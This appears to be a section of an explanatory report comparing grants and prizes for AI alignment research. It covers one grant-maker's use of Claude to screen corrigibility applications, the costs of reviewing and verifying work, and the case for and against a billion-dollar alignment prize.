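Unlike prize judges, who read results, grant-makers have to read proposals. *How I'm evaluating corrigibility grant applications* (Harms, 2026) describes one grant-maker's process. Harms read every application himself and thought about 75% were not promising. He then had Claude, an AI model, assess 93 of them independently. This took about 13 hours, and he spent much of that time on other work. He also held video calls with a few finalists.

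Harms and Claude disagreed about whether an application was promising in 21% of cases. Harms came round to Claude's view in most of these, so the check changed his mind about roughly 13% of all applications. These were proposals he had at first liked (9% of all applications) or dismissed (4%). Nobody knows whether the changes were improvements. Claude gave exactly the same rating as Harms 73% of the time, but Harms points out that rating every application "Not Promising" would have matched his ratings more often.

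Applicants can game this process just as contestants can game a benchmark. Harms became suspicious of people who cited his work superficially, since an AI assistant had probably told them to. He counts obviously machine-written text against an application, and admits that this may hurt brilliant outsiders who can't write a convincing application. Publishing his methods makes gaming easier, but he thinks the openness is worth it.

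AISI reduces the reading by taking applications in two stages. Applicants first send an expression of interest, and AISI asks only those who pass for a full proposal and a budget. The table roughly compares the costs of choosing recipients, using invented reading times and a rate of $150 an hour.

| Programme | Assumed reading time | Cost of reading | Share of the money awarded |
|---|---|---|---|
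| Corrigibility grants | 30 minutes for each of 100 applications | $7,500 | 6% |
| Alignment Project | 1 hour for each of 800 first applications, 12 hours for each of 101 full ones | $302,000 | About 1% |
| AI Alignment Awards | 2 hours for each of 118 entries | $35,400 | 35% to 62% |
| ChatGPT Feedback Contest | 10 minutes for each of 1,500 entries | $37,500 | 375% |

The grants look much cheaper to administer relative to the money awarded, mainly because they are larger. If a $10 million prize attracted 118 entries, reading them would also cost little relative to the award, though the prize would probably need more careful judging.

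The comparison is unfair to prizes in another way. Screening a proposal only predicts whether the research will work, so a funder that wants to know whether it did has to check the result later. If each check took three days of expert time, or $3,600, checking all eight corrigibility grants would cost $28,800. Checking all 118 entries in AI Alignment Awards would cost about $425,000, several times what the contest paid out. A grant-maker knows in advance how many results it will have to check, but the organizer of an open contest has to deal with however many entries arrive.

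Applying for grants also takes up researchers' time. If each of Harms's 100 applicants spent four hours on a proposal, they spent 400 hours in total, probably far more than he spent reading. He says he likes his retroactive prizes partly because they need no application. But researchers who do the work in the hope of a prize and don't win can lose months instead of hours.

### Comparing prizes with grants

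None of these programmes assigned similar teams at random to prizes and grants. The Corrigibility Research Fund comes closest to a fair comparison, because one manager gave out both in the same year for the same subject. But he gave prizes to people who had already done good work and most of the grants to newcomers, so if the prizewinners produce better research next year, that will be partly because of how he chose them. Hudson received both a prize of $14,000 and a grant of $20,000, so Hudson's later work can't show whether prizes or grants work better.

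The fund could learn more by randomising among the roughly 15% of applications that Harms rated as promising but not very promising. He could offer some of those applicants a grant and promise others a prize for the projects they proposed. With only about 15 such teams in a round, collecting enough cases would take years. By the earlier calculation, each group would need about 75 projects even with perfect verification, and Harms's judgement of a corrigibility paper is far from perfect.

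It would be easier for funders to publish what became of the work, and they could start now. Two or three years after each award, they could ask whether anyone had built on the result, whether an AI developer had adopted it and whether it had held up. The Google researchers did this unintentionally for the Inverse Scaling Prize. Without such checks, a contest looks successful if it attracts many entries and pays some winners, as the ChatGPT Feedback Contest did.

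### A prize of a billion dollars

Some people think the prizes have been too small. Delaney suggests a grand prize of perhaps billions of dollars for solving alignment, paid only if a varied panel of safety researchers agreed with high certainty that someone had solved it. Rethink Priorities examined a similar idea in 2022, when the Future Fund still had money and people were discussing a $1 billion prize.

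The main argument for a famous prize is that it could attract brilliant people who would never apply for a safety grant. To estimate how much work such a prize might attract, Rethink Priorities looked at the Millennium Prizes, which offer $1 million for each of seven famous mathematical problems. It took an existing guess that people had spent a million hours on one of the problems and multiplied it by seven. It then supposed that an alignment prize might attract a fortieth as many hours, or a quarter as many if it was exceptionally successful. For comparison, it estimated that people had spent about 3.1 million hours on AI safety up to then.

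| | 175,000 hours of research | 1.75 million hours of research |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour with a prize of $1 billion | $5,700 | $570 |
| Cost per hour with a prize of $100 million | $570 | $57 |

Rethink Priorities gave the second column only a 5% chance. It also thought somewhat less of the idea because the Millennium Prizes benefit from the prestige of their problems among mathematicians. Many mathematicians would surely have worked on those problems without a prize, so even the baseline of seven million hours is weak evidence of how much research prize money can buy.

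However, the table overstates the cost in one respect, because its figures include the full prize even though nobody may win it. If the chance that anyone would win were 10%, the average payment on a $1 billion prize would be $100 million, and the first figure would fall from $5,700 to about $570 an hour. Teams would consider those odds too. If they valued their time at $150 an hour and cared only about money, a 10% chance of $1 billion would justify at most about 670,000 hours from all of them together.

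A prize of this size would still do little to slow a leading AI company. A 10% chance of winning $1 billion would compensate the company for less than two days of delay, based on the earlier estimate of what a lead in the race is worth. The prize would mean much more to a university group, if it could find the money to start.

Even the people who have argued for a very large prize have doubts. Delaney expects alignment to improve through many small steps, so he doesn't think a single prize at the end is the best approach. Rethink Priorities was "mildly excited" about a prize, but only if it was run especially well. Its assessment was based on about 16 hours of work by someone with no experience of running prizes. The biggest obstacle was that nobody had a question worth the money. The question would have to be important, difficult, open to outsiders and clear enough that a winner could prove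 success. Before anyone announced a prize, Rethink Priorities wanted nearly all alignment researchers to accept the question and a strong sceptic to look for faults in it.

A bad prize question could send thousands of people towards useless work, or towards research that makes AI more capable. The prize money might also do more if it paid very high salaries to alignment researchers, who would then work on the problem full-time instead of spending ten hours on it out of curiosity. One person Rethink Priorities consulted preferred several prizes of $10 million, each aimed at a different group, such as mathematicians or machine learning engineers.

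A large prize also makes each judging error more expensive. If the prize attracts 100 worthless entries and the panel has a 1% chance of accepting each, there is a 63% chance that it accepts at least one. The funder could then lose $1 billion on a method that doesn't work. Worse, developers might believe the panel and use the method. Delaney's very high bar is meant to prevent this, but it also makes the panel more likely to reject a real solution or take years to accept one.

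Money may not be what attracts good entrants. Austin thinks that prize enthusiasts overrate the size of the purse and underrate the work of finding contestants, making it easy to take part and giving quick feedback. He found the entries to a blog's book review contest better than those to some essay prizes with large purses. Another commenter, Chris Leong, replied that money can help a new prize gain prestige.

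If nobody wins, the funder keeps its money, but Rethink Priorities warns that the field's reputation may suffer. A billion-dollar prize would attract reporters from the start, and they would probably ask why alignment researchers had spent years judging entries without rewarding any.
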